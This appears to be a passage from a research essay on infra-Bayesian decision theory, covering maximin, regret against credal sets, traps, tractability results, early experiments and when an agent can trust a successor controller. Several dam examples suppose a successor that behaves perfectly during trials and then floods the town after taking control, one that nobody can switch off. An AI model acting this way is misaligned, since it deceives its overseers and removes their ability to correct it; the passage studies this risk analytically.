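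The agent can also learn that things are better than they might have been. Suppose it can bet a dollar at even odds that the next odd-numbered bit will be a 1, and can do this 1,000 times. It gives equal weight to a broad hypothesis, that the odd-numbered bits could be anything, and a narrow one, that each is a 1 with probability at least 0.7, whatever came before. Never betting is worth $0. Always betting loses $1,000 in the worst case of the broad hypothesis and gains $400 in the worst case of the narrow one, so it is worth −$300. A third policy is to bet until the agent is $20 behind and then stop. This loses at most $20 under the broad hypothesis, and under the narrow one the agent almost never has to stop, so it still gains about $400. This policy is therefore worth about $190, so the agent tries betting and gives up only if it falls $20 behind.

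Pessimism is sometimes correct. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, the opponent really is trying to produce the worst case. Kosoy told AXRP that good performance in such games follows trivially. For other games, Kosoy conjectured in 2021 that infra-Bayesian agents would learn to play only rationalizable strategies, meaning those that make sense against some opponent who is also playing sensibly. This result, if true, wouldn't require the players to share a reflective oracle.

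An agent choosing under a set of distributions could use minimax regret instead of maximin. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for each environment and minimizes the largest shortfall. In the coin example, the best possible results are 1 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" and naming the face shown both have a largest shortfall of 0.5, so minimax regret ranks them equally. The argument for maximin is that it maximizes the result the agent can guarantee. adamShimi traces the choice of maximin to Kosoy and Appel's outlook as theoretical computer scientists, who look for worst-case guarantees when they have no probabilities to work with. The argument is weaker for an agent that would accept some risk of a bad result to get a better one most of the time.

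Learning also can't remove all of the pessimism. In the dam example, suppose A can first watch B in 100 free practice seasons, and will hand over control only if B keeps a model town dry in at least 97 of them. As before, A puts a weight of 0.8 on B being at least 99% reliable in every season. If the other 0.2 is on B having some fixed but unknown reliability, a controller worse than A would almost certainly fail the trial. A can then count on about 0.9 even in the worst case of that hypothesis, and the whole plan is worth about 0.97. But if the other 0.2 is on B doing anything at all, the worst case is a controller that performs perfectly in practice and then floods the town. The plan is then worth about 0.79, less than the 0.9 that A gets by keeping control, and a longer trial wouldn't help.

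## 2023–2026: what has been proved and tested for imprecise hypotheses

Maximin is a rule for choosing when a hypothesis leaves part of the world unspecified. A learning agent starts with many such hypotheses and doesn't know which one is true, so it will make mistakes before it finds out. The theory needs a proof that these mistakes do little harm and that the agent ends up behaving well in a world it can't fully describe.

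When the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses, learning theorists usually look for an agnostic guarantee, which says that in any environment the learner will do about as well as the best policy in some fixed collection. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) write in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that such guarantees are hard to obtain except when the learner only has to predict labels from examples. In reinforcement learning, an agnostic learner usually needs an impractical amount of data. Infra-Bayesian theory instead assumes partial realizability, which means that one of its incomplete hypotheses is true, and the agent only has to match what that hypothesis guarantees.

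### Regret against a credal set

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A gambling machine has two arms, and each pull pays 1 or nothing. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, chooses the exact probabilities each round.

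Arm 1 is worth at least 0.3 per pull and arm 2 at least 0.4, so the most that the agent can guarantee itself is 0.4 per round. In general, a hypothesis h gives each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. If h* is the true hypothesis and r is the reward, the best guaranteed value per round is

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r],$$

and the regret over T rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

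An agent that always pulls arm 2 never has positive regret in this sense, and it can expect a total reward of at least 400 over 1,000 rounds. But if the adversary sets arm 1 to 0.7 and arm 2 to 0.4 throughout, always pulling arm 1 would earn an expected 700. Ordinary regret would count the 300 difference against the agent, while regret against a credal set ignores it because the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that extra reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, accepts this weaker notion of regret in exchange for assuming less about the world.

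The agent has something to learn if it doesn't know the ranges. "Learnable" means the same for a class of these hypotheses as for a class of environments, except that this regret replaces the ordinary kind. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, from February 2023, proves that any class of hypotheses about a machine with finitely many arms is learnable. The agent can learn by pulling the arm with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often.

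An adversary who knows this policy might try to mislead the agent. For example, suppose arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.7 for the first 100 rounds and 0.3 after that, while arm 2 always gives 0.4. Leaving aside luck and the occasional experiments, the agent keeps pulling arm 1 until its average falls to 0.4, which takes another 300 rounds. By then the agent has earned 70 + 90 = 160 in 400 rounds, or 0.4 per round. This is the same as arm 2 would have given, because the high early rewards that misled the agent offset the low later ones.

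The post also reports a more general theorem of Kosoy's for environments with hidden states. The adversary influences how the state changes, within limits set by the hypothesis. The class is learnable if there are finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does.

### Traps

The condition that the agent can always get back rules out traps. Traps can make even a class of two environments unlearnable. Suppose an agent must first drink from one of two bottles. In environment A the left bottle is fatal, and in environment B the right one is. The agent receives a reward of 1 per round if it survives and 0 if it dies.

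The only experiment that would tell environments A and B apart may kill the agent. If the agent drinks from the left bottle with probability p, its regret per round is p in A and 1 − p in B. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, however long the agent might have lived.

Credal sets don't help, since an ordinary environment is a hypothesis whose credal sets each contain one distribution. The agent could replace A and B with a single vaguer hypothesis, that one of the bottles is fatal. If it can flip a coin that the environment can't predict, its best guarantee is ½ per round. Letting the coin choose the bottle achieves this with zero regret, but the agent still dies half the time. Low regret against a credal set may therefore mean only that the best guarantee was low.

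An agent with a prior can still choose sensibly. If it gives A 90% weight, it should drink from the right bottle. But its safety depends on the prior being good, because it can't learn from a mistake. *Performance guarantees* points out that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to act when there might be traps, although the real world is full of them. Handing control to a successor that nobody can switch off could be such a trap.

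### What low regret doesn't rule out

Even without traps, an infra-Bayesian learner can behave foolishly and still have low regret. *Performance guarantees* returns to the policy that keeps taking a bad action as long as the observed bits alternate, and examines whether imprecise hypotheses would rule it out.

For illustration, suppose that the agent loses 1 point each turn it takes the bad action and 3 points each time it observes a 1, and that its actions don't affect the bits. Each of its hypotheses gives a range for the probability of a 1 on each turn, regardless of the earlier bits. If a hypothesis leaves the bits partly to chance, the alternating pattern soon breaks and the agent switches to the good action. If it lets an adversary choose the bits freely, the adversary does the most damage by showing only 1s, which makes the agent lose 3 points per turn. Alternating the bits to provoke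 the bad action would make the agent lose only 2.5 per turn, an average of 1.5 from the bits plus 1 from the action. The flaw therefore has almost no effect on the policy's worst-case loss, and the policy has low regret against every hypothesis. But in a world where the bits alternate, the agent loses 2.5 points per turn when it could have lost 1.5.

Imprecise hypotheses have an advantage on the sequence that marks the square-free numbers (those that no square larger than 1 divides). No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence exactly, but a simple one describes much of it: the bits at multiples of 4 or 9 are 0, and the others could be anything.

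Under this hypothesis, an adversary can show a 1 in two thirds of the turns, which makes the agent lose 2 per turn on average. If the agent took the bad action whenever it saw the square-free pattern, the adversary would do better to show that pattern. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so the agent would lose about 1.82 per turn from the bits and another 1 from its bad actions, or 2.82 in total. A good policy loses at most 2 per turn, so this habit would cause a regret of 0.82 per turn, and no policy with low regret can have it. A classical learner whose hypotheses are ordinary finite-state environments is not protected from the habit in this way.

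The guarantee limits the agent's total loss, so if the world is better than the hypothesis guarantees, the agent can lose the difference through bad actions and still stay within the limit. In the square-free world, the loss from the bits is 0.18 per turn lower than the hypothesis allows, so the agent can take the bad action in at most about 18% of turns. In the alternating world, the loss from the bits is 1.5 per turn lower, which is enough for the agent to take the bad action every turn.

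The post illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent expects the rest of its life to go as badly as its hypotheses allow. If the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, these unexplained pleasures may be worth more to it than avoiding a burn, and the guarantee does not prevent it from touching the stove again.

One proposed solution is to add hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be, such as "the stove burns, and the rest of the world causes an average loss of at most 1 per turn". It is hard to choose the period for this average. If the hypothesis specifies a fixed number of turns, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate it. If it covers the agent's whole life, it has to refer to how long the agent will live, and allowing this would also allow hypotheses that no agent can test without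 risking a large loss. For example, a stove might burn the agent for half its life and then start turning things into gold. To test this hypothesis, the agent would have to endure half a lifetime of burns, possibly for nothing, but it might miss the gold if it didn't.

The post concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", but that the theory may still be a step forward. The hope is to find a class of hypotheses small enough to fit in the agent's head but detailed enough to leave little good luck unexplained in any realistic environment. The author doubts that theory alone can settle what "realistic" means, and discusses broader doubts in a companion post, "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism".

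Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, which any learner has to do, and added that early chemists may also have looked foolish to their neighbours. The author answered that the agent in the example has already learned that the stove burns, so it is odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee. Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't imply that the agent will leave the stove alone, but thought that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made doing so worthwhile.

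This reply makes the stove example less worrying in practice, but it relies on the algorithm having a good property that isn't part of the theorem. Kosoy tried to find a stronger criterion that would rule out the behaviour. One idea was to require the agent to converge on a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the environment. Kosoy withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, without any policy being optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to stop testing the stove, since touching it might always have some undiscovered benefit.

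Kosoy was more optimistic about finding a suitable class. Deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains. Kosoy expects this to have a mathematical explanation, probably a prior that is both rich and practical to use, but nobody has yet found such a prior.

### Learning with infinitely many actions

When the number of arms is limited, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits are enough. They do nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight. The arm with the best guarantee earns at least V* per round on average, so these algorithms also have low regret against the credal set. But the known bounds grow with the number of arms, so they give no guarantee for an agent that chooses from a continuous range.

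Kosoy's 2024 thesis deals with this case. In one example, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the city doesn't know that number. Whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. If the average wait is 5 seconds on the road to the beach and 15 on the road to the cinema, the worst case is that everybody goes to the cinema. The city wants settings that keep total waiting time low however the residents divide their trips.

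An ordinary stochastic model doesn't fit, because the division between beach and cinema has no fixed probabilities. Adversarial bandit algorithms for infinitely many arms need the reward to vary smoothly with the action, but drivers might suddenly change their route when a red light lasts longer than some threshold. Kosoy requires only the set of possible responses to vary in a regular way, and the adversary can react to the action arbitrarily within that set.

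The theorem has several other conditions. A hypothesis can constrain only the average outcome of each action, and only through linear equations. The reward has to be convex in the outcome and can't change too steeply. The hypotheses also need a description with a fixed number of unknown parameters, which enter the equations linearly. The regret over N rounds then grows no faster than

$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\, \sqrt{N},$$

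apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. Here D_Z is the number of parameters, D_W is the number of equations and R measures how large the parameters can be. The number of actions doesn't appear. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many rounds leads to only about ten times as much regret, so the regret per round falls to about a tenth.

The remaining quantity, S, measures how sharply the solutions of the equations cut through the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes fill a disc of radius 1, and the hypothesis confines the average outcome to a straight line. If the line only touches the edge of the disc, the adversary has one point to choose from. Moving the line inwards by 0.0002 lets the adversary choose any point up to 0.02 away in either direction along the line. A tiny error about the hypothesis then becomes an error a hundred times larger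 about what the adversary can do, so the bound gets worse as S approaches zero.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set. If the optimistic guess was wrong in a way that matters, the agent soon shrinks the set, and this can happen only a limited number of times. For classes whose hypotheses are separated clearly enough, Kosoy proves a much better regret bound, which grows with the logarithm of N.

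The restriction to equations excludes some of the most natural imprecise hypotheses, such as "heads has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6" and the ranges for the two-armed machine, because these are inequalities. This isn't a problem with two arms, since adversarial bandit algorithms can handle that case. But Kosoy reports that with infinitely many actions, even simple hypotheses that only limit the expected reward often lead to poor regret bounds.

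### From bandits to environments with states

In a bandit problem, earlier actions don't affect later rounds, but for most agents they do. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, a general measure of how hard a learning problem is. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Dylan Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) had defined this coefficient for ordinary hypotheses. If it is small, the learner can choose its actions so that in every round it either has low regret or gains useful information.

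Appel and Kosoy's "fuzzy" version for credal sets is

$$\min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^{M}-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;\Big|\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The learner has a current estimate M̄ of how its actions affect outcomes. It chooses a probability distribution p over actions, and an adversary then chooses a distribution μ over hypotheses M. The first expectation is the average gap between the best value that M guarantees and the value of the learner's action under M̄. The second measures how far the outcomes under M̄ are from those that M allows. The adversary tries to make the gap large, but must pick hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from M̄ on average.

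Because the limit applies to the average squared distance, a hypothesis that exceeds it can still count in part. Suppose a hypothesis has a squared distance of 2ε² from M̄, twice the limit. The adversary can't give it full weight but can give it a weight of one half, so half of the resulting regret counts. A strict limit on each hypothesis would exclude it.

According to Kosoy and Pathak, the resulting theory gives regret bounds for a setting that includes linear bandits with credal sets and reinforcement learning in environments with a manageable number of states. This goes beyond the 2023 result for environments with hidden states, which was only that regret per round eventually vanishes. Appel and Kosoy don't address how much computation the learner needs.

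### How much computation the learner needs

An agent smaller than its world is short of computing power as well as data, so a regret bound is of limited use if no practical program can achieve it. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which a practical program can achieve such a bound. The possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome, and the solutions to these equations have to cut clearly through the boundary.

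Their learner uses an ellipsoid to record which average outcomes it has seen with which actions. It assumes that the adversary can produce only outcomes that fit this record, and chooses the action with the best worst case under that assumption. This is optimistic, because the adversary may be able to produce outcomes it hasn't used yet. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The learner may never discover every outcome the adversary could produce, but it doesn't need to know about the ones the adversary never uses.

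In a simple version, the learner repeats each action for a block of n rounds. Random noise in the average is then about 1/√n, so an ordinary block adds about n/√n = √n to the regret. Over T rounds there are T/n blocks, which together add about T/√n. A block with a surprise can add up to n, but each surprise increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of surprises grows only with the logarithm of n. The total is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3) as well. For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the regret is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

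A better version ends a block as soon as the evidence of a surprise is strong enough. This reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their notes. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a known lower bound.

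The learner also has to find the best action in each block. Kosoy and Pathak reduce this to optimizing a quadratic objective under a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints, which a known algorithm does in polynomial time.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Another is letting the actions form a general shape with flat sides. In both cases, finding the action with the best guarantee is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding this action is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

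The simplex result matters most because finite lists of outcomes are common. In another example from Kosoy's thesis, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month and sees which of three symptoms occur, so there are eight possible outcomes. A problem with eight outcomes may still be tractable, since NP-hardness concerns how the computation grows with the size of the problem. But the 2024 theorem covers finite lists of any length, and it now appears that no practical learner can achieve its bound in general. Kosoy introduced incomplete models for agents that lack the computing power for an exact hypothesis, but many incomplete hypotheses also take too much computation to use.

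### The first experiments

Nearly all work on infra-Bayesianism before May 2026, including Gelb's August 2025 account of learnability, was theoretical. That month, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation for reinforcement learning. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. An infradistribution may contain infinitely many pairs of a measure and a constant, but the program stores only the corner points that can determine the worst case, much as a polygon can be described by its corners.

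They first gave the agent a single probability distribution, so that there was no imprecision. On four two-armed bandits, its choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

On the machine with payout probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2. Compared with the better arm in each round, it can lose at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one pair of probabilities from a corner of the allowed region. An agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1, and can lose up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also have chosen arm 2. They stress that neither agent learns in this test. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept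 paying more.

Aryal and colleagues then tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is sometimes wrong and the prizes are $10 and $1 instead of $1,000,000 and $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below 0.55. But it had been given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test shows that it calculates correctly from a complete description, not that it can learn about a predictor.

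The last experiment did involve learning. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent wasn't told which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but left the probability of a risky world imprecise. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a prior probability of either 99% or 1%, and chose arms greedily or by Thompson sampling.

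| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior weight on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
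| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is the ordinary kind, measured against the best policy for the actual world. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Pulling the dangerous arm then loses an average of 10 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 9.6 relative to the other arm, so in the median risky run the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once. In a safe world, pulling the worse arm loses 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent did so in 99 of the 100 rounds, to avoid a danger that wasn't there.

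The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than the Bayesians only when risky worlds were common and the Bayesians had assumed they were rare. With an accurate prior, the greedy Bayesian did exactly as well. An inaccurate prior could also be enough, because a Bayesian that knows which arm has the higher reward will avoid that arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%, since the arm gains only 0.4 per pull and the danger carries a penalty of 10.

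The "trap bandit" experiment contains no trap in the learning-theoretic sense, because the agent goes on playing after a catastrophe. More importantly, the Bayesians' hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, so the true one was always among them, and the agents that did badly had given it too little weight. The experiment therefore tests caution about a bad prior. Testing non-realizability would require an environment that none of the Bayesians' hypotheses describes but that satisfies one of the infra-Bayesian's constraints, as the square-free sequence does.

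Aryal and colleagues say that their implementation is limited to small hypothesis spaces, that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that extending the implementation to large or continuous problems remains an open problem.

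## 2016–2026: is an unpredictable successor the same as a missing hypothesis?

An agent can fail to predict its successor because none of its hypotheses describes the successor correctly, or because it has the correct description but can't calculate what follows from it. These failures can occur separately, but Kosoy tends to treat both as non-realizability. In the 2022 AXRP interview, Kosoy listed agents that try to build agents smarter than themselves among the subjects that run into non-realizability.

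### Four dams

Suppose agent A runs a dam and is thinking of handing it over to a controller B. A's hypothesis class may or may not contain the true description of the river and the controller, and A may or may not be able to work out what B will do. This gives four combinations:

| | A can work out B's choices | A can't work out B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| **True description in A's class** | A model river in a tank, and a controller that opens the gate at 5 metres | The same tank, and a controller that searches through 10¹⁵ plans |
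| **True description missing** | A real river, and a controller that opens the gate at 5 metres | A real river, and a controller that searches through 10¹⁵ plans |

In the example of the tank with the searching controller, A has the program that drives the tank and B's source code, and it may even be certain that both are right. A isn't missing a hypothesis, but if it can check only 10⁹ plans before it has to decide, tracing B's search would take a million times too long.

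With the real river and the simple controller, A knows how B will respond to any water level. But the river depends on weather and upstream landowners in ways that none of A's hypotheses describes correctly, so A doesn't know what levels to expect or what will happen to the town when the gate opens.

The remedies are different too. A faster computer would let A predict the searching controller in the tank without any new hypothesis. On the real river, a better hypothesis about rain would help, but a faster computer running the same hypotheses would only produce the same wrong forecasts sooner. The better hypothesis about rain wouldn't help with the tank. So if a hypothesis is just a description, an unpredictable successor and a missing hypothesis are different problems. A designer with a clever controller and a real river has both problems, so they are easy to confuse.

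### What counts as a hypothesis

In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, one of the posts that became Demski and Garrabrant's survey, an imagined programmer complains that nobody would ever run a theorist's model, and the theorist replies that it was never meant to be run. The two would similarly disagree about whether B's source code is one of A's hypotheses. The theorist would count it, and the programmer would not if A could never get a forecast from it in time.

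The programmer's requirement can be written as a limit on the class. Let c(h) be the number of steps that A needs to get its forecasts from hypothesis h, and let N be the number of steps it can afford. The class is then

$$H_N = \{\,h : c(h) \le N\,\}.$$

If A can check only 10⁹ plans, B's code is not in this class, and neither is any other exact forecast of B unless someone finds a shortcut. The tank with the searching controller has become non-realizable, although the tank and the controller have not changed.

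The simple controller on the real river is still non-realizable but predictable. So under the programmer's definition, the truth is missing from the class whenever B's choices are too hard to predict, but it can also be missing for other reasons. This agrees with Kosoy's 2021 remark to AXRP that one can view the problem of self-reflection as a special case of non-realizability. Under the theorist's definition, neither problem implies the other.

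The same disagreement recurs throughout the comments under *World-models containing self-models*. Its author, Daniel, suspected that ordinary computable agents could learn models of themselves without much trouble. He described an agent that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then plans by searching through sequences of actions. One of its actions gives a high reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

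For example, suppose an episode has ten steps, each ordinary step gives a reward of 1, and the special action gives 5. The agent plans to take the special action and then continue collecting rewards for nine more steps, for a total of at least 14. If it takes the special action at the start, it gets 5 and then nothing, when it could have had 10 by avoiding the action. More training doesn't help, because the agent's model of what each action does is correct. Its error is assuming it will be free to choose its later actions.

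Daniel's solution was a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so learns what the agent tends to do. A commenter called Jessica replied that such a model leaves out the agent's source code. If some branch of the code has never run, a record of past behaviour can't show what it will do. This is a serious limitation for a designer, who has no record of a successor that hasn't been switched on yet.

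Daniel still thought that a hypothesis containing the agent should count as "in its class", even if evaluating it would take logical uncertainty or "other magic". Jessica answered with the argument from computing power that Kosoy's agenda also uses. She thought that understanding how a hypothesis could still reason about the agent would solve much of the problems of logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Daniel concluded that the two seemed like "two sides of the same coin", and Jessica agreed that everything she knew of fitted this view.

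That seems right about prediction but not about trust. Suppose B will open either the left gate or the right gate, and A, after thinking as well as it can, gives each a probability of 50%. A has dealt with its logical uncertainty, but it still doesn't know whether B will open the correct gate. Conversely, A might have good reason to think that B will open the correct gate without having an opinion about which gate that is. Jessica came close to this point when she wrote that a bounded theory needs "a story for why a weak agent can reason about a smart agent".

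### Delegating without naming an action

An incomplete model can express such a reason. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and A's own plan for the dam is worth 0.6. Let M be the set of all distributions under which handing the dam to B has an expected utility of at least 0.8. M is convex, because if two distributions each give at least 0.8, any mixture of them does too.

B always opens the left gate under some distributions in M and always opens the right gate under others. Under still others, its choice depends on a calculation that A could never finish. A doesn't have to check each distribution, because the worst case is 0.8 by definition. If A were certain of M, it would hand over the dam, since 0.8 is more than 0.6.

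Now suppose that A gives M a weight of 0.7 and gives the remaining 0.3 to the hypothesis that B may do anything, for which the worst case is 0. Handing over is then worth

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.56,$$

so A keeps the dam. With a weight of w on M, handing over is worth 0.8w, which is more than 0.6 only if w is above 0.75.

A Bayesian might treat "B may do anything" as an even spread of outcomes with an average of 0.5. Handing over would then be worth 0.71, and the Bayesian would go ahead. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses because it doesn't assume that unknown behaviour will be average.

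Limiting the damage B could do may change A's decision without making B more trustworthy. If an emergency spillway guaranteed a utility of at least 0.2 whatever B did, handing over would be worth 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so A would hand over.

The minimum over M is closely related to the quantifier rule that MIRI's researchers used. A minimum is at least 0.8 exactly when every member is:

$$\min_{\mu \in M}\mathbb{E}_\mu[U] \ge 0.8 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{for every } \mu \in M:\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[U] \ge 0.8.$$

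The earlier rule was "for every action b, if B does b, then b leads to the goal". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust in similarly general terms, as a formal proof that any later agent's conclusions will be true. Neither version implies that opening every gate in a storm is safe. The condition "if B does b" excludes actions that B won't take, and M excludes distributions under which B does badly too often.

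In the 2013 work, however, A had to prove the general statement from B's code, and the Löbian obstacle prevented this. With a credal set, the general statement is part of the definition of M, so A doesn't need to prove it. A could just as easily define a set with a minimum of 0.99. The hard part of trusting B is now deciding how much weight to give M.

One benefit of the change is that a hypothesis about expected utility can cover the whole future, including any successors B goes on to build, whereas a descending series of theories allows only a limited number of handovers. But doubts can still accumulate. If each handover has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that fourteen in a row go well is about 49%.

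### Where the 0.8 comes from

As in the example of the practice seasons, A can't learn from trials whether M is true, because no number of them can distinguish a reliable controller from one that performs perfectly until it takes over and then floods the town. The evidence that would distinguish them comes only after the handover, when A may no longer be able to use it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the initial agent as having all the power in one sense, because it decides what successor to build, while in another sense the successor has all of it, because it is much more intelligent. If A can't take back control, a bad handover is a trap. A bound showing that regret grows like √T over T rounds gives A no useful assurance about a decision it makes only once.

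Demski and colleagues make the same point about an agent that changes itself permanently. At any finite time, it has seen only part of the consequences, so it can't learn whether such changes are good.

Experience with other successors may help. A chess program's rating rises fairly regularly with its search depth, so a programmer can estimate an improved version's strength before building it. Similarly, if fifty controllers have worked well on fifty dams, A has some reason to expect the next one to work. But A has to assume that the new controller resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. That assumption is least secure when the new controller is much more intelligent than the others, which is also when A most needs the estimate.

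A proof might provide only part of the number. Like Fallenstein and Soares's agents, A might prove that handing over is at least as good as a fallback, here its own plan. That proof would guarantee 0.6. The other 0.2 depends on B finding something better, and A may not be able to prove that B will unless A does the search itself. The guarantee of 0.6 would still be valuable, because handing over would then do no harm.

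Any such proof also needs assumptions about the river. If A proves that B will keep the town dry on a river that behaves like one of A's hypotheses, and the real river doesn't behave like any of them, the proof is valid but doesn't apply to it. A credal set could help, because A could try to prove that B does well under every distribution in the set. Such a proof would let A trust B without predicting B's reasoning, and it would apply to the real river as long as the true distribution was in the set, even if A had no hypothesis that fully described the river.

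The kind of self-trust that logical inductors have doesn't require a proof about B's code. But it only carries an estimate back from a later time to an earlier one, so A still needs a reason to expect the later estimate to be 0.8. The self-trust theorem also doesn't cover cases where B reasons in a completely different way from A.

### Beliefs about what programs output

In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that comes closer to covering both problems. They wanted hypotheses that describe the whole world, including the agent, instead of only what the agent will see.

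The laws of physics describe fields and particles, so an agent that uses them to predict what its camera will show also needs "bridge rules" that translate one into the other. Kosoy told AXRP that these rules may be far more complex than the physics. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera. A system that thinks in terms of pixels could easily consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, because that condition is simple to express in pixels. A physicist would find this theory bizarre, since nothing in physics makes one camera under one towel special.

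A physicalist agent describes the world from a bird's-eye view. It knows its own source code and looks for places in that world where the code is running. It expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. If its code isn't running anywhere in a hypothetical world, the agent can more or less ignore that world.

To do this, the agent needs beliefs about programs as well as physical objects. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of joint distributions over program outputs and the state of the physical world. Roughly, a program counts as running in a world if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different.

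Joint beliefs of this kind can represent trust in a successor whose code is known but too slow to run. Suppose storms on A's river come in 100 equally likely types. For each type, a very slow simulation C would show which of two gates to open. B is a faster program that also names a gate, though still too slow for A to run on every type. A's own simple rule is right for 60 types. Now consider the hypothesis:

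- The gate that B names is the gate that opens.
- B and C give the same answer for at least 80 of the 100 types.

This hypothesis doesn't specify B's answer for any storm, but it gives B at least an 80% chance of opening the correct gate. If B agrees with C that often, the hypothesis is true, even though A can't work out what B will do. A can also use the same hypothesis to leave the river partly unspecified, for example by allowing any rainfall up to some limit. A single set of distributions then covers both B's output, which A can't compute, and the river, which A can't fully describe.

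Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism already deals with logical uncertainty to some extent, and handles it better if the agent has a computer to experiment on, much like the metacognitive agents of the 2023 agenda. Physicalism adds a way to apply these beliefs to a world that contains the agent.

Experiments could give A some reason to believe the 80% figure without flooding anyone. Suppose A picks 20 of the 100 storm types at random and runs both programs on each. If B agreed with C on fewer than 80 of the 100 types, the chance that they would agree on all 20 tested would be at most about 0.5%.

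A has to run the slow simulation to check each answer. It may have time to do this only for easy storms, while B's main advantage is likely to be on hard ones, so the sample isn't random. The trial also assumes that B gives the same answer in a test as it would at the dam, and that the list of 100 types is complete. Physicalism lets A state precisely what it would have to believe about B, but A still needs evidence.

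### Tiling with probabilities

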